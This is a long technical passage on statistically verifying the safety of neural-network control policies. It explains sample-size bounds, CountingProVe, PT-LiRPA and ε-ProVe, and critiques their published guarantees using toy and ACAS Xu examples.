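Engineers who license nuclear reactors use the same formula with R = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, which requires 59 runs of an accident simulation. They take the highest result as a limit that should cover 95% of outcomes. Pál and Makai call it a "remarkable weakness" in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that repeating the procedure gives a higher limit with non-negligible probability. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated samples of 59 runs. On average, about 952 of 1,000 such limits should cover 95% of outcomes, consistent with δ = 0.05, yet about half the samples had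 a higher maximum than the one before. This follows because two samples of equal size are equally likely to contain the larger maximum.

The toy policy behaves the same way. If one run at c = 1.95 finds no unsafe input, a second run with new draws will find one 82% of the time, and the first run's claim will still be true. But a developer who repeats the test until it passes loses the guarantee. On a region just over the limit, the chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts is about 9%, compared with 0.1% for a single attempt.

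### What δ refers to

For a given policy and region, the claim "at least 99.5% is safe" is either true or false. At c = 1.95, for example, the square certainly contains unsafe inputs, and they certainly make up less than 0.5% of it. The sample is random, and δ limits how often an unlucky sample leads the verifier to a false claim. A δ of 0.001 therefore doesn't mean that the policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe. In the RF-ProVe paper, Marzari and colleagues write the result as Pr[p < R] < δ once all the draws are safe. This probability is over the random samples, because p doesn't change from one run to the next.

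The probability that an accepted region breaks the limit depends on which regions were likely to begin with. If every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, that probability is Rⁿ⁺¹, almost exactly the figure given by the misreading. Other starting assumptions give very different answers. Suppose a search tests a million boxes just over the limit and a thousand that are wholly safe. With 1,379 draws per box, about a thousand of the bad boxes pass along with all the safe ones, so about half of the accepted boxes break the limit. Real searches should do much better, because a box that straddles the border between safe and unsafe usually has far more than 0.5% on the wrong side and almost never passes.

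### Many regions at once

A verifier that checks a list of regions can be wrong about each one. If it tests 1,024 boxes that are all just over the limit, with 1,379 draws each, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

The standard correction is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total at δ for m boxes, the verifier allows each box an error of δ/m, so that

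n ≥ ln(δ/m) / ln R.

For 1,024 boxes, this gives 2,761 draws per box, or about 2.8 million in total. A thousandfold increase in the number of boxes only doubles the draws per box, because m appears inside a logarithm.

Marzari and colleagues say that RF-ProVe uses under 1.5 million draws in total for up to 1,024 boxes, with the same R and δ. That total is consistent with 1,379 draws per box but not with 2,761, so the 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, not to the whole list.

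The ε-ProVe paper does correct for the number of regions. Marzari and colleagues write α for the confidence that all m regions meet the limit together, and require

n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m)).

This version relies on the verifier sampling each region independently, which the union bound does not require. The difference is negligible. For 10,000 regions and 99.9% confidence, both give 3,216 draws. The paper quotes 3,250 and uses 3,500 in its experiments.

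Its theorem only requires m to be at least the number of regions the tool returns, but m should be at least the number it tests. In the example with a million bad boxes, correcting for only the two thousand accepted ones would ignore most of the chances for error. A search that halves boxes also tests every larger box it later splits. Fixing this takes few extra draws, since doubling m adds 138 per region, and the 3,500 draws in the experiments are enough for about 41,600 tests.

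### Conditions on the draws

The verifier has to choose the region before it draws the sample. Suppose it draws 1,500 points from the toy square at c = 1.8, and about 30 of them land in the unsafe triangle. If it then cuts a pinhole around each of those 30, the rest of the square contains about 1,470 draws, all of them safe. That is more than the formula requires, yet almost 2% of the remaining area is unsafe. Boxes are too coarse to leave out pinholes, but a program that shapes its boxes around the safe draws has the same problem to a lesser degree. Testing each finished box with fresh draws avoids this. RF-ProVe does so for most candidates, but accepts a box without fresh draws if enough of the points that shaped it lie inside.

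The guarantee also requires the network to stay the same. An engineer who retrains a policy on the unsafe draws and then tests it on the same sample learns whether the training worked on those points, but little about the rest of the region.

The draws must also be independent. A driving simulator can log 1,379 states in a minute, but each is close to the one before, and the whole log may cover only one approach to one obstacle. The calculation pⁿ doesn't apply to such a sample, however long it is.

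The remaining condition is that "share" means share of volume when the draws are uniform, and a region with a small share of the volume can still be wide when there are many inputs. In the toy square, a smaller square that fills 0.5% of the area has sides 7% as long. With the eight inputs of Dubins rejoin, a box that fills 0.5% of the region spans about 52% of the range of every input. With the 22 inputs of the navigation task, it spans about 79%. A region can therefore pass the test and still contain an unsafe pocket that covers much of the range of each input.

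The derivation does not require uniform draws. If the verifier draws states from another distribution, such as the distribution of states encountered in operation, the same n bounds the unsafe share under that distribution.

### Why sampling avoids the hardness

Counting a policy's violations exactly is #P-complete, as the previous section explained. With 1,379 draws, a verifier solves an easier problem. It estimates the violation rate, as a share of the region's volume, to within a fixed number of percentage points. This limit applies to the additive error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true rate. The relative error is that difference divided by the true rate. At c = 1.95, the true rate is 0.125%, so an estimate of zero has an additive error of only 0.125 percentage points but a relative error of 100%.

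Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues (2013) point out in *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* that randomness alone may not make hard problems easy, but combining it with tolerance for error can. If the density of errors in a system exceeds a chosen threshold, random testing finds an error with high probability in polynomial time, but this is not guaranteed below the threshold.

A relative guarantee would have no threshold. Suppose a fast algorithm could always estimate the number of violations to within a factor of two. It would have to return zero for a policy with no violations and at least one half for a policy with one or more. The estimate would therefore show whether any violation exists, which is the NP-complete problem that ordinary verifiers solve.

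Letting the algorithm make random choices probably doesn't help. *On randomized counting versus randomised decision* (2018) notes that counting problems equivalent to #SAT, the problem of counting a logical formula's solutions, have no efficient relative approximation unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomized algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it at least half the time. Few computer scientists expect RP to contain all of NP. The construction from 3-SAT in the previous section turns each solution of a formula into exactly one violation, so the same limit applies to networks. In the ε-ProVe paper, Marzari and colleagues mention only the result for deterministic algorithms, which on its own wouldn't rule out a relative guarantee for a method that samples.

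If a formula has 100 variables and one solution, the corresponding network violates its property on one input out of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A sample of 1,379 inputs will almost certainly miss the violation, and the claim that at least 99.5% of inputs are safe will still be true. Finding the violation with 99.9% probability would require sampling about 9 × 10³⁰ inputs.

Knowing of one violation doesn't make it easy to approximate how many there are. *Self-reducible with easy decision version counting problems admit additive error approximation* (2016) studies a class of counting problems in which it is easy to tell whether any solution exists. Its algorithm achieves any chosen additive error ε in time proportional to 1/ε², times a factor that depends on the size of the problem, but a relative approximation for the whole class would imply NP = RP.

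Even deciding whether the rate is above or below a fixed limit can be hard. *Approximate Counting and Quantum Computation* (2009) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a formula is true for more than a given fraction of all assignments, such as a half or a quarter. Wilks's test avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to accept every region that meets the limit. With 1,379 draws and a limit of 0.5%, a region that is 0.005% unsafe passes 93% of the time, but one that is 0.25% unsafe passes only 3% of the time. When a region fails, the verifier has found an unsafe input but hasn't shown that the region exceeds the limit.

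## Bounding the unsafe share and the network's outputs by sampling

The test in the previous section either accepts a region as at least 99.5% safe or makes no claim. An engineer who wants to rank policies needs an estimate of each policy's violation rate, with lower and upper bounds. In their 2023 counting paper, Marzari and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, CountingProVe, which uses sampling to shrink the problem until an exact counter can solve it.

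### How CountingProVe works

A single run goes as follows.

1. Try to count the violations exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second. If the counter finishes, go to step 5.
2. Draw random inputs from the current piece of X and keep those that violate the property.
3. Find the median of these violations along one input and cut the piece there, so that each side contains about half of them. Successive cuts use the inputs in turn.
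4. Toss a fair coin to choose which side to keep, discard the other, and return to step 1.
5. After s cuts, multiply the last piece's violation rate by its share of X. Multiply the result by 2ˢ to undo the halvings, and by 2^(−β) as a small safety discount.

The algorithm repeats this t times and returns the smallest estimate as a lower bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues made 17 cuts before first calling the counter on their two-input networks and 45 on the larger ones, because the pieces would obviously be too large before then.

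The toy policy with c = 1.8 shows why the scaling works. Its unsafe triangle fills 2% of the square, and the median of x1 over the triangle is about 0.941. Cutting the square there puts half the triangle, or 1% of the square's area, on each side. The right side has 5.9% of the area and a violation rate of 17.1%, while the left side has 94.1% of the area and a rate of 1.06%. Whichever side the coin selects, multiplying its violation rate by its share of the area and then by two gives 2%, the unsafe share of the whole square.

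### Why the lower bound holds

Because the coin is fair, a violation survives each cut with probability 1/2, wherever the cut falls. It survives s cuts with probability 2^(−s), so multiplying the surviving share by 2ˢ gives the right answer on average. The discount then lowers that average:

expected estimate = 2^(−β) × true violation rate.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. The true rate is 2^β times the average estimate, so a single run overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest estimate from t independent runs is too high only if all t estimates are, so it is a correct lower bound with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt).

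Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a single run overestimates is then at most 98.6%, but the probability that all 350 do is at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

The proof holds even if the cuts are poor. If the first cut through the toy square is at x1 = 0.5, all the violations are on the right. Half of the runs then return 0, so the smallest estimate is almost certainly 0, a correct but useless lower bound. The accuracy of the medians affects only how tight the bounds are. On a two-input network, the final interval was 13.8 percentage points wide when the algorithm used 500,000 samples to find its medians, and 2.2 points wide with five million.

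To get an upper bound on the violation rate, the algorithm runs again with safe and unsafe swapped. This gives a lower bound on the safe rate, which is then subtracted from 1. Marzari and colleagues claim the same confidence for the two bounds together as for each alone. Strictly, the two error probabilities add up, so the guaranteed confidence for the whole interval is 98.4%, not the 99% they report.

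The discount also limits how narrow the interval can be. A run returns on average 2^(−β) of the true rate, and the smallest of several runs can't average more than that. The same is true of the safe rate. Since the two rates sum to 1, the interval's average width is at least 1 − 2^(−β), even with perfect cuts. This explains most of the widths that Marzari and colleagues measured on a network with a true rate of 55.22%:

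| β | Runs t | Narrowest possible average width | Measured width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 1.4 points | 3.4 points | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 6.7 points | 7.8 points | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 64.6 points | 65.0 points | 32 s |

Halving β roughly halves the minimum width, but keeping the same confidence then takes twice as many runs.

### Results against exact counting

On the two-input network with a violation rate of 20.78%, exact counting took 234 minutes, while CountingProVe took 42 minutes to return an interval from 19.7% to 22.6%. On networks with five inputs, exact counting never finished within 24 hours, while CountingProVe took about two hours on small random networks and about four on ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu intervals for property φ2 were 2.83 percentage points wide on average.

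These gains come from the shrinking, not from a faster counter. For the last step of CountingProVe, Marzari and colleagues used one of the counters that had timed out, and they got an interval from 92.42% to 96.22% for a five-input network in about three hours.

### A million plain samples

A much simpler way to estimate a violation rate is to draw random inputs from X and report the share that violate the property. Marzari and colleagues did this in the ε-ProVe paper to check their own results. For ACAS Xu network 2.1, a million samples took 0.6 seconds and gave a violation rate of 0.75%.

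Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of such an estimate. For n independent samples, the probability that the estimate is off by at least ε is at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting this to 1% for a million samples gives ε = 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points. The violation rate of network 2.1 therefore lies between 0.59% and 0.91% with 99% confidence. CountingProVe took 246 minutes on the same network and returned an interval from 0.45% to 5.01%, fourteen times as wide. Sampling was about 25,000 times faster, a gap too large to be explained by the experiments running on different computers.

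| ACAS Xu network, property φ2 | CountingProVe | Time | Million samples, with Hoeffding's margin | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min | 0.59% to 0.91% | 0.6 s |
| 2.3 | 1.23% to 4.21% | 241 min | 1.62% to 1.94% | 0.5 s |
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min | 2.49% to 2.81% | 0.5 s |
| 4.9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 247 min | 0% to 0.31% | 0.5 s |

The CountingProVe intervals for these networks all overlap, so only the intervals from plain sampling, which don't overlap, can be used to rank the four policies. CountingProVe also uses more samples to find a median (three million for ACAS Xu) than plain sampling uses in total.

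Network 4.9 is the only one in the table where CountingProVe has the better lower bound. This is because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a rate near 50%, where estimates vary most. An interval based on the binomial distribution accounts for the low rate. From the same million samples, it puts network 2.1 between 0.73% and 0.77% and network 4.9 between about 0.14% and 0.16%, which removes CountingProVe's advantage on network 4.9.

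*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) defends the slower counting methods. It describes sampling as orders of magnitude faster but slightly less precise, and warns that sampling can miss very small violation rates. On ACAS Xu, however, sampling is clearly more precise than CountingProVe. The warning about small rates is fair, because the lower bound is zero whenever the sample misses every violation.

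In principle, CountingProVe could do better here because its error is relative. With perfectly balanced cuts, it returns 98.6% of the true rate, however small that rate is. But balancing the cuts requires sampled violations, which also come from uniform sampling. When the sample contains none, the algorithm cuts at random, most runs discard the violations, and the smallest estimate is zero. This is why the algorithm can be fast and always give a valid guarantee without contradicting the hardness results in the previous section.

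CountingProVe might become useful for rare violations if another method, such as a gradient-based search for counterexamples, found them instead of uniform sampling. The theorem would still hold, because it does not depend on where the cuts are made. CountingProVe takes its basic idea from work on counting the solutions of logical formulas, where solutions can be far too rare to find by uniform sampling. The ACAS Xu networks violate φ2 on about one input in a hundred, so the method's extra steps bring no benefit there.

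An engineer willing to wait hours could also try to compute bounds that hold with certainty. Boetius and colleagues argue that such bounds are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications. However, they can take too long to compute. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports that a branch-and-bound method timed out on every ACAS Xu benchmark in its comparison.

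### Sampling inside the network

Sampling can also speed up an ordinary verifier. Linear relaxation bounds an unstable ReLU with lines that depend on l and u, the lowest and highest values that can enter the neuron. Verifiers normally prove a range for these values, and the ranges tend to get looser from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces the proven ranges with sampled ones. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the region and records the smallest and largest values that enter each neuron. The rest of the calculation stays the same, including the last step, which minimises the resulting linear function over the whole region.

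In the paper's worked example, a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons has a true minimum output of −33. Standard linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −42, and PT-LiRPA gives −34.9, which is much closer and still correct.

It could have been incorrect, because a sampled range always lies inside the true range. On the toy policy's undecided box, the neuron's input runs from −0.3 to 0.2. Suppose a thousand samples only give values from −0.29 to 0.19. The upper line for that sampled range is correct everywhere inside it, but at the corner (1, 1), where the neuron outputs 0.2, the line gives 0.194, which is too low for an upper bound.

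The linear functions therefore bound the network's output only with some probability, so any verdict that a region is safe is also probabilistic. A concrete counterexample is still certain, because anyone can check it by running the network. Marzari and colleagues offer two versions of the guarantee.

### A guarantee for most of the region

The weaker version states that, with confidence ψ, the linear lower bound holds on at least a fraction R of the region. It applies the sample-size formula to each of the network's m neurons and divides the permitted error among them, so each neuron needs

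n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

fresh samples. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons, R = 99.5% and ψ = 99%, this is about 618,000 samples per neuron. (The true requirement is somewhat higher, because the paper uses the one-sided formula for a range with two ends.)

If the resulting bound is positive everywhere, then with 99% confidence at least 99.5% of the region is safe. Sampling the network's output and ignoring the hidden neurons can give the same guarantee with only 919 samples in total. For this kind of verdict, the relaxation adds computation but no assurance, so the case for PT-LiRPA depends on its stronger version.

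### A guarantee for the whole region

In the stronger version, the bound is claimed to hold for every input in the region with confidence 1 − 2mp, where p is the permitted probability of error at each end of each neuron's range. This version widens every sampled range by an estimate of how far the true extreme lies beyond it. The estimate comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. If the two smallest sampled values are far apart, the true minimum is probably well below both.

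Unlike the weaker version, this requires that the values near the minimum follow a particular limiting pattern and that the sample be large enough to reveal it. Marzari and colleagues say the pattern holds for smooth networks. For ReLU networks, they propose first splitting every ReLU into its active and inactive cases, which brings back the huge number of cases that sampling was meant to avoid. In their worked example, the upper end of the widened output range is still slightly below the true maximum.

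The assumption is hardest to defend when there are many inputs. For example, a first-layer neuron that weights 784 pixels equally reaches its extreme values at opposite corners of the box, where every pixel is at its limit. In 350,000 uniform samples, the number used in most of the experiments, the most extreme value is typically only about a tenth of the way from the centre to the true extreme. The correction has to extrapolate the rest.

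There also seems to be an error in the printed correction, which subtracts

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1)

from the smallest sampled value Y₁, where Y₂ is the second smallest. The exponent a describes how quickly inputs become more common away from the minimum: the share of inputs whose value is within d of it grows like dᵃ. Under that definition, the ratio of the two values' distances from the true minimum, raised to the power a, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in large samples. It follows that the exponent should be −1/a. For a first-layer neuron with five inputs, a is 5, and with p = 1% the printed formula would miss the true minimum about 22% of the time.

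Even with the right exponent, the bound doesn't always support the stated confidence. One set of experiments uses p = 0.01 and claims at least 99% confidence, but with m = 1,000 neurons, 1 − 2mp would be −19, which guarantees nothing. Reaching 99% would require p = 0.000005. Later experiments do require 1 − 2mp to be at least 99%, but the paper states the same 1 − 2mp for the whole branch and bound search. PT-LiRPA draws new samples each time the search splits the region, and each new set of ranges could be wrong. A union bound would multiply the error probability by the number of regions examined, so after 100 regions at 99% each, it would guarantee nothing.

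The bounds can still be correct in practice. On one handwritten-digit image, Marzari and colleagues compared PT-LiRPA with exact calculation on all ten outputs of a network. Its bounds contained the exact range every time and were tighter than those of α-CROWN, a sound method. Linear relaxation loosens the bounds, which can make up for errors in the sampled ranges. The comparison is good evidence that the method works in practice, but it doesn't establish a confidence level.

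### Gains on competition benchmarks

Marzari and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN with and without PT-LiRPA on four benchmarks from the 2022 and 2023 editions of the main competition for neural network verifiers.

| Benchmark | Safe / unsafe / undecided, α,β-CROWN | Time | Safe / unsafe / undecided, with PT-LiRPA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property φ3 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 16 s |
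| TllVerifyBench (two-input networks) | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 s | 15 / 17 / 0 | 92 s |
| CIFAR biasfield (image classifier) | 69 / 1 / 2 | 1,554 s | 71 / 1 / 0 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 15 / 3 / 6 | 1,430 s | 21 / 3 / 0 | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA could add little on small networks, because the sound verifier already settled every case. On the image classifiers, it cut the time by more than two thirds and settled all eight cases that had remained undecided. The paper says the method gives up 0.01% of confidence, but the stated confidence level of 99% means that it gives up 1%.

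A second experiment measured how large a disturbance each method could certify on ten images per network. PT-LiRPA certified disturbances up to 3.62 times as large as those of CROWN, an early sound method, and at least 1.5 times as large as those of newer sound methods on the one network where the paper compares them. It also certified disturbances up to 3.31 times as large as those of PROVEN and up to 2.26 times as large as those of randomized smoothing, although smoothing did better on one of the seven networks. PROVEN and randomized smoothing, both from 2019, get their probabilistic guarantees by assuming a distribution for the noise on the input. The comparison with smoothing isn't quite direct, because smoothing certifies a modified classifier that averages over noisy copies of the input.

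The eight newly decided cases are the best argument for PT-LiRPA but also the hardest to check. PT-LiRPA declared all eight safe after a search for counterexamples found none. The sound verifier ran out of time on each of them, so the experiment has no independent result to compare with PT-LiRPA's.

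## Locating safe and unsafe regions with ε-ProVe

ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the sampling test inside branch and bound to find where a policy is safe and where it fails.

As before, a single added output node is negative exactly where the policy violates the property. ε-ProVe puts the whole domain on a list of unchecked regions and then works through the list.

1. Take a region and draw n random inputs from it.
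2. Run the network on them and record the smallest and largest outputs. These are the ends of the region's estimated range.
3. If the smallest output is at least zero, label the region safe. If the largest output is negative, label it unsafe.
4. Otherwise, the region is unknown. Cut it in two along one input and put both pieces on the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty or every remaining piece has reached the resolution ξ.

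Both results exclude any pieces that are still unknown at the end. This reduces coverage but can't make a returned region wrong.

A sampled range lies inside the true range, so ε-ProVe errs in the opposite direction from a sound verifier. Its "safe" and "unsafe" labels can be wrong, but a region it labels "unknown" is always mixed, because ε-ProVe has drawn both a safe and an unsafe input from it. ε-ProVe therefore never cuts a region that is entirely safe, whereas a sound verifier's loose ranges can make it cut such regions many times unnecessarily.

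### Three cuts on the toy policy

For the toy policy with c = 1.8, the added node computes −ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.8), which is zero where the car brakes and negative where it wrongly accelerates. The table shows the search with 3,500 samples per region, the number Marzari and colleagues use. Each cut splits a region in half.

| Region | Unsafe share | Expected unsafe draws | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | 2% | 70 | unknown, cut at x1 = 0.5 |
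| x1 below 0.5 | 0% | 0 | safe |
| x1 above 0.5 | 4% | 140 | unknown, cut at x2 = 0.5 |
| x1 above 0.5, x2 below 0.5 | 0% | 0 | safe |
| both above 0.5 | 8% | 280 | unknown, cut at x1 = 0.75 |
| x1 from 0.5 to 0.75, x2 above 0.5 | 0% | 0 | safe |
| x1 above 0.75, x2 above 0.5 | 16% | 560 | unknown |

After three cuts, the safe boxes cover 87.5% of the square. Interval arithmetic gave the same boxes earlier because its ranges are exact for a single-neuron network.

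When violations are rare, all the points that ε-ProVe samples from the whole square can be safe. It then stops immediately and returns the square as one safe box. With 3,500 sampled points, this happens in about 1 in 80 runs at c = 1.95 and in 84% of runs at c = 1.99.

### The theorem

Marzari and colleagues prove two guarantees for a domain with d inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. They take n from the sample-size formula, corrected for the number of regions. With the chosen confidence, both guarantees then hold together:

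- **Safety:** at most a fraction 1 − R of each returned safe box is unsafe.
- **Coverage:** the safe boxes fill at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the safe set's volume. Here k is the largest whole number for which the safe set divides into boxes with sides of at least kξ, and the proof needs k to be 3 or more.

With k = 20, for example, the coverage guarantee is 81% for two inputs and 59% for five.

The safety guarantee follows directly from the sampling test, because each region is tested on fresh samples. The coverage guarantee needs a lemma about grids. Repeated halving always cuts at the same places (halves, quarters, eighths), so the corners of the returned boxes lie on a grid with spacing ξ. The true safe boxes usually don't line up with that grid, but by the lemma, any box with sides of at least kξ contains a grid-aligned box with at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of its volume.

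This is because trimming one side of the box to the nearest grid lines removes less than one cell at each end, so a side at least k cells long loses less than two cells. With ξ = 1/8, for example, a side from 0.1 to 0.6 is four cells long. The trimmed side runs from 0.125 to 0.5, which is three cells, or 75% of the original. The lemma guarantees only 50% for k = 4. The exponent is d because each of the d sides can shrink in this way.

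Every grid cell inside a trimmed box is entirely safe. If the search keeps cutting around such a cell, it eventually tests the cell alone, finds only safe draws and returns it. ε-ProVe can lose the cell only by labelling a larger region around it unsafe, after n draws that all happened to be violations. To exclude this, the theorem requires

R > 1 − ξ^d.

With the theorem's confidence, at most a fraction 1 − R of a region labelled unsafe is actually safe. Under this condition, the volume of a single cell, ξ^d, is larger than that fraction of the region's volume, even when the region is the whole domain.

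### Where the coverage guarantee applies

This condition limits the coverage guarantee to policies with very few inputs. No side of a box can be longer than 1, so k ≥ 3 means that ξ is at most 1/3. Marzari and colleagues use R = 0.995, which requires ξ^d to exceed 0.005. The largest possible value of ξ^d is about 0.012 with four inputs and 0.0041 with five, so at this R the guarantee can apply to at most four inputs. It therefore cannot apply to ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, or to the navigation policies, which have 22.

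This limit follows from the theorem's premises by simple arithmetic, but it does not appear in the paper. The premises are the same in the conference paper, its longer version and Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*.

Halving makes the limit even stricter, because ξ is then a power of 1/2 and can be at most 1/4. The next table gives the finest resolution the condition allows at R = 0.995 and the most coverage the theorem can guarantee at that resolution.

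| Inputs | Finest ξ allowed | Highest guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/128 | 98.4% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 56.3% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 12.5% |
| 4 or more | none | none |

Even these figures assume the most favourable case, in which the whole domain is safe and k equals 1/ξ.

Raising R doesn't help much. For five inputs and ξ = 1/32, the condition requires about 540 million draws per region (at 99.9% confidence over 10,000 regions). The guaranteed coverage would then be at most 72%.

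The theorem also requires the safe set to divide exactly into boxes. A set with a slanted edge can't be divided this way, so no suitable k exists for the toy policy. A ReLU network's safe set has flat edges that are usually slanted, so most real policies have the same problem.

Both problems have a fairly cheap repair, which Marzari and colleagues don't state but which their proof supports. Let V be the volume of any part of the safe set that does divide into boxes with sides of at least kξ, and let U be the total volume of the boxes labelled unsafe. At most a fraction 1 − R of U is really safe, so the returned safe boxes have a volume of at least

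((k − 2)/k)^d · V − (1 − R) · U.

This version needs no condition linking R to ξ. On the toy policy with ξ = 1/64, two boxes with sides of at least 0.2 fill 96% of the square, which allows k = 12. The formula then guarantees that the safe boxes cover at least about 67% of the square. Halving boxes down to a resolution of 1/64 produces safe boxes that cover 97.8% of it.

The repaired version still weakens quickly as inputs are added. To make the factor ((k − 2)/k)^d at least 90%, k must be at least 96 for five inputs and 419 for 22. With five inputs, that requires halving each input at least seven times, or at least 35 successive cuts. Marzari and colleagues stop after 18 cuts in their experiments.

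Eighteen successive halvings leave a region with 1/262,144 of the domain's volume, however many inputs there are. This is far below the 0.5% the theorem requires, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply even to the paper's two-input networks. The program also places each cut where it best separates the safe samples from the unsafe ones, instead of halving the region, and one of the boxes it returned is only 0.0002 wide.

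The safety guarantee holds for any number of inputs, any resolution and any way of choosing the cuts, as long as the algorithm draws new samples for each new region.

### Results

The theorem doesn't guarantee coverage in these experiments, so the evidence for coverage comes from comparing the boxes' total volume with an independent figure for the safe share. That figure is an exact count for the small networks and an estimate from a million random inputs for the others.

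| Network | Safe boxes | Share of domain covered | Safe share of domain | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, Model_2_20 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact, 234 min) | 0.4 s |
| Two inputs, Model_2_56 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact, 196 min) | 0.3 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, property φ2 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampled) | 26.9 s |
| Navigation, Model_MN_1 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampled) | 60.6 s |
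| Navigation, Model_MN_3 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% (sampled) | 75.5 s |

On the two-input networks, ε-ProVe takes less than half a second, while exact counting takes over three hours. Marzari and colleagues report that its safe shares are 0.74% and 1.75% below the exact ones, in relative terms. The gap for Model_2_20 may be 0.9% rather than 0.74%, because the 2023 counting paper lists what appears to be the same network with a violation rate of 20.78%. On the navigation policies, the gap is 4% to 5%.

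On ACAS Xu 2.1, the safe boxes miss only 1.8% of the safe set. However, they leave out 2.53% of the domain, and only 0.75% of the domain is unsafe, so 70% of the volume outside the boxes is safe. A shield that treated everything outside the boxes as unsafe would intervene needlessly in that 70%.

For the rate alone, plain sampling is again faster and more accurate. The extra time that ε-ProVe takes buys the locations.

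ε-ProVe returned the whole domain as one safe box for a second navigation policy and for ACAS Xu network 3.3. Marzari and colleagues confirmed both results with VeriNet, a sound verifier. That also suggests that network 3.3 doesn't belong on the 2023 paper's list of violating networks. Wholly safe networks are an easy test, though, because every draw from them is safe and the search always stops at the first region.

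A better test of the safety guarantee used a third two-input network. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on each of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had returned as safe. The counter found no violations in 250 of them, and violation rates of 0.031% and 0.0488% in the other two. The paper gives the permitted rate as 0.05%, but R = 0.995 permits 0.5%, so the higher of the two rates is only about a tenth of the limit. Both boxes are tiny, and the unsafe inputs inside them make up about five billionths of the domain.

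Cuts placed at sampled points tend to produce such boxes. In the toy square at c = 1.8, suppose the first cut is at the smallest x1 of any unsafe draw. That value is typically about 0.82, but the unsafe triangle begins at 0.8, so the piece to the left of the cut contains the triangle's tip, which takes up about 0.02% of the piece's area. A little under half the time, all the fresh draws miss the tip and ε-ProVe returns the piece as safe.

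A sound tool can check the boxes afterwards, as the exact counter did here. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses sampled regions only to guide training and a sound verifier to give the final guarantee.

### Why the boxes multiply

On the 32 ACAS Xu networks in which the full results show violations of φ2, ε-ProVe returned between 601 and 2,875 safe boxes each. Some of this fragmentation is the unavoidable staircase along a slanted edge. The toy policy at c = 1.8 gives exact numbers, again with halving:

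| Resolution ξ | Safe boxes | Unsafe boxes | Unknown pieces | Share of unsafe triangle covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 59% |
| 1/32 | 15 | 5 | 13 | 73% |
| 1/64 | 29 | 11 | 25 | 81% |
| 1/128 | 42 | 35 | 51 | 92% |

Sampling error has almost no effect here, and an exact checker would return the same boxes. Every box that crosses the boundary between safe and unsafe regions has at least 1% of its area on each side, and 3,500 random samples would almost never all miss an area that large.

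The rest of the fragmentation comes from how the search divides the square. Its cuts form a single decision tree, in which each cut splits the whole current region and later cuts can't undo it, so the final boxes never overlap. The first halving puts x1 = 0.49 and x1 = 0.51 in separate boxes, even though the policy behaves identically on both sides over most of the square.

If boxes could overlap, three would cover 99% of the toy policy's safe set: one with x1 up to 0.8, one with x2 up to 0.8, and one with both inputs up to 0.9. The tree needs 15 boxes to cover that much, and its seven boxes at ξ = 1/16 cover 98%.

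The choice of cuts also matters a great deal. Marzari and colleagues compared five rules, and the thesis by Marzari gives the results for ACAS Xu 2.1:

| Input to cut | Position of the cut | Safe boxes | Share covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| widest | median of the safe draws | 3,540 | 97.32% | 29 s |
| widest | mean of the safe draws | 1,613 | 97.24% | 39 s |
| random | median of the safe draws | 22,853 | 83% | 260 s |
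| random | mean of the safe draws | 31,515 | 78.09% | 300 s |
| best separation | best separation | 2,462 | 97.47% | 27 s |

Cutting a random input produces about ten times as many boxes and covers less, probably because many of those cuts don't separate safe from unsafe inputs but still count toward the limit of 18. Marzari and colleagues prefer the separation rule, which is the fastest on all three networks they tried. However, cutting the widest input at the mean gives a third fewer boxes on ACAS Xu 2.1 and slightly fewer on Model_MN_3, with almost the same coverage.

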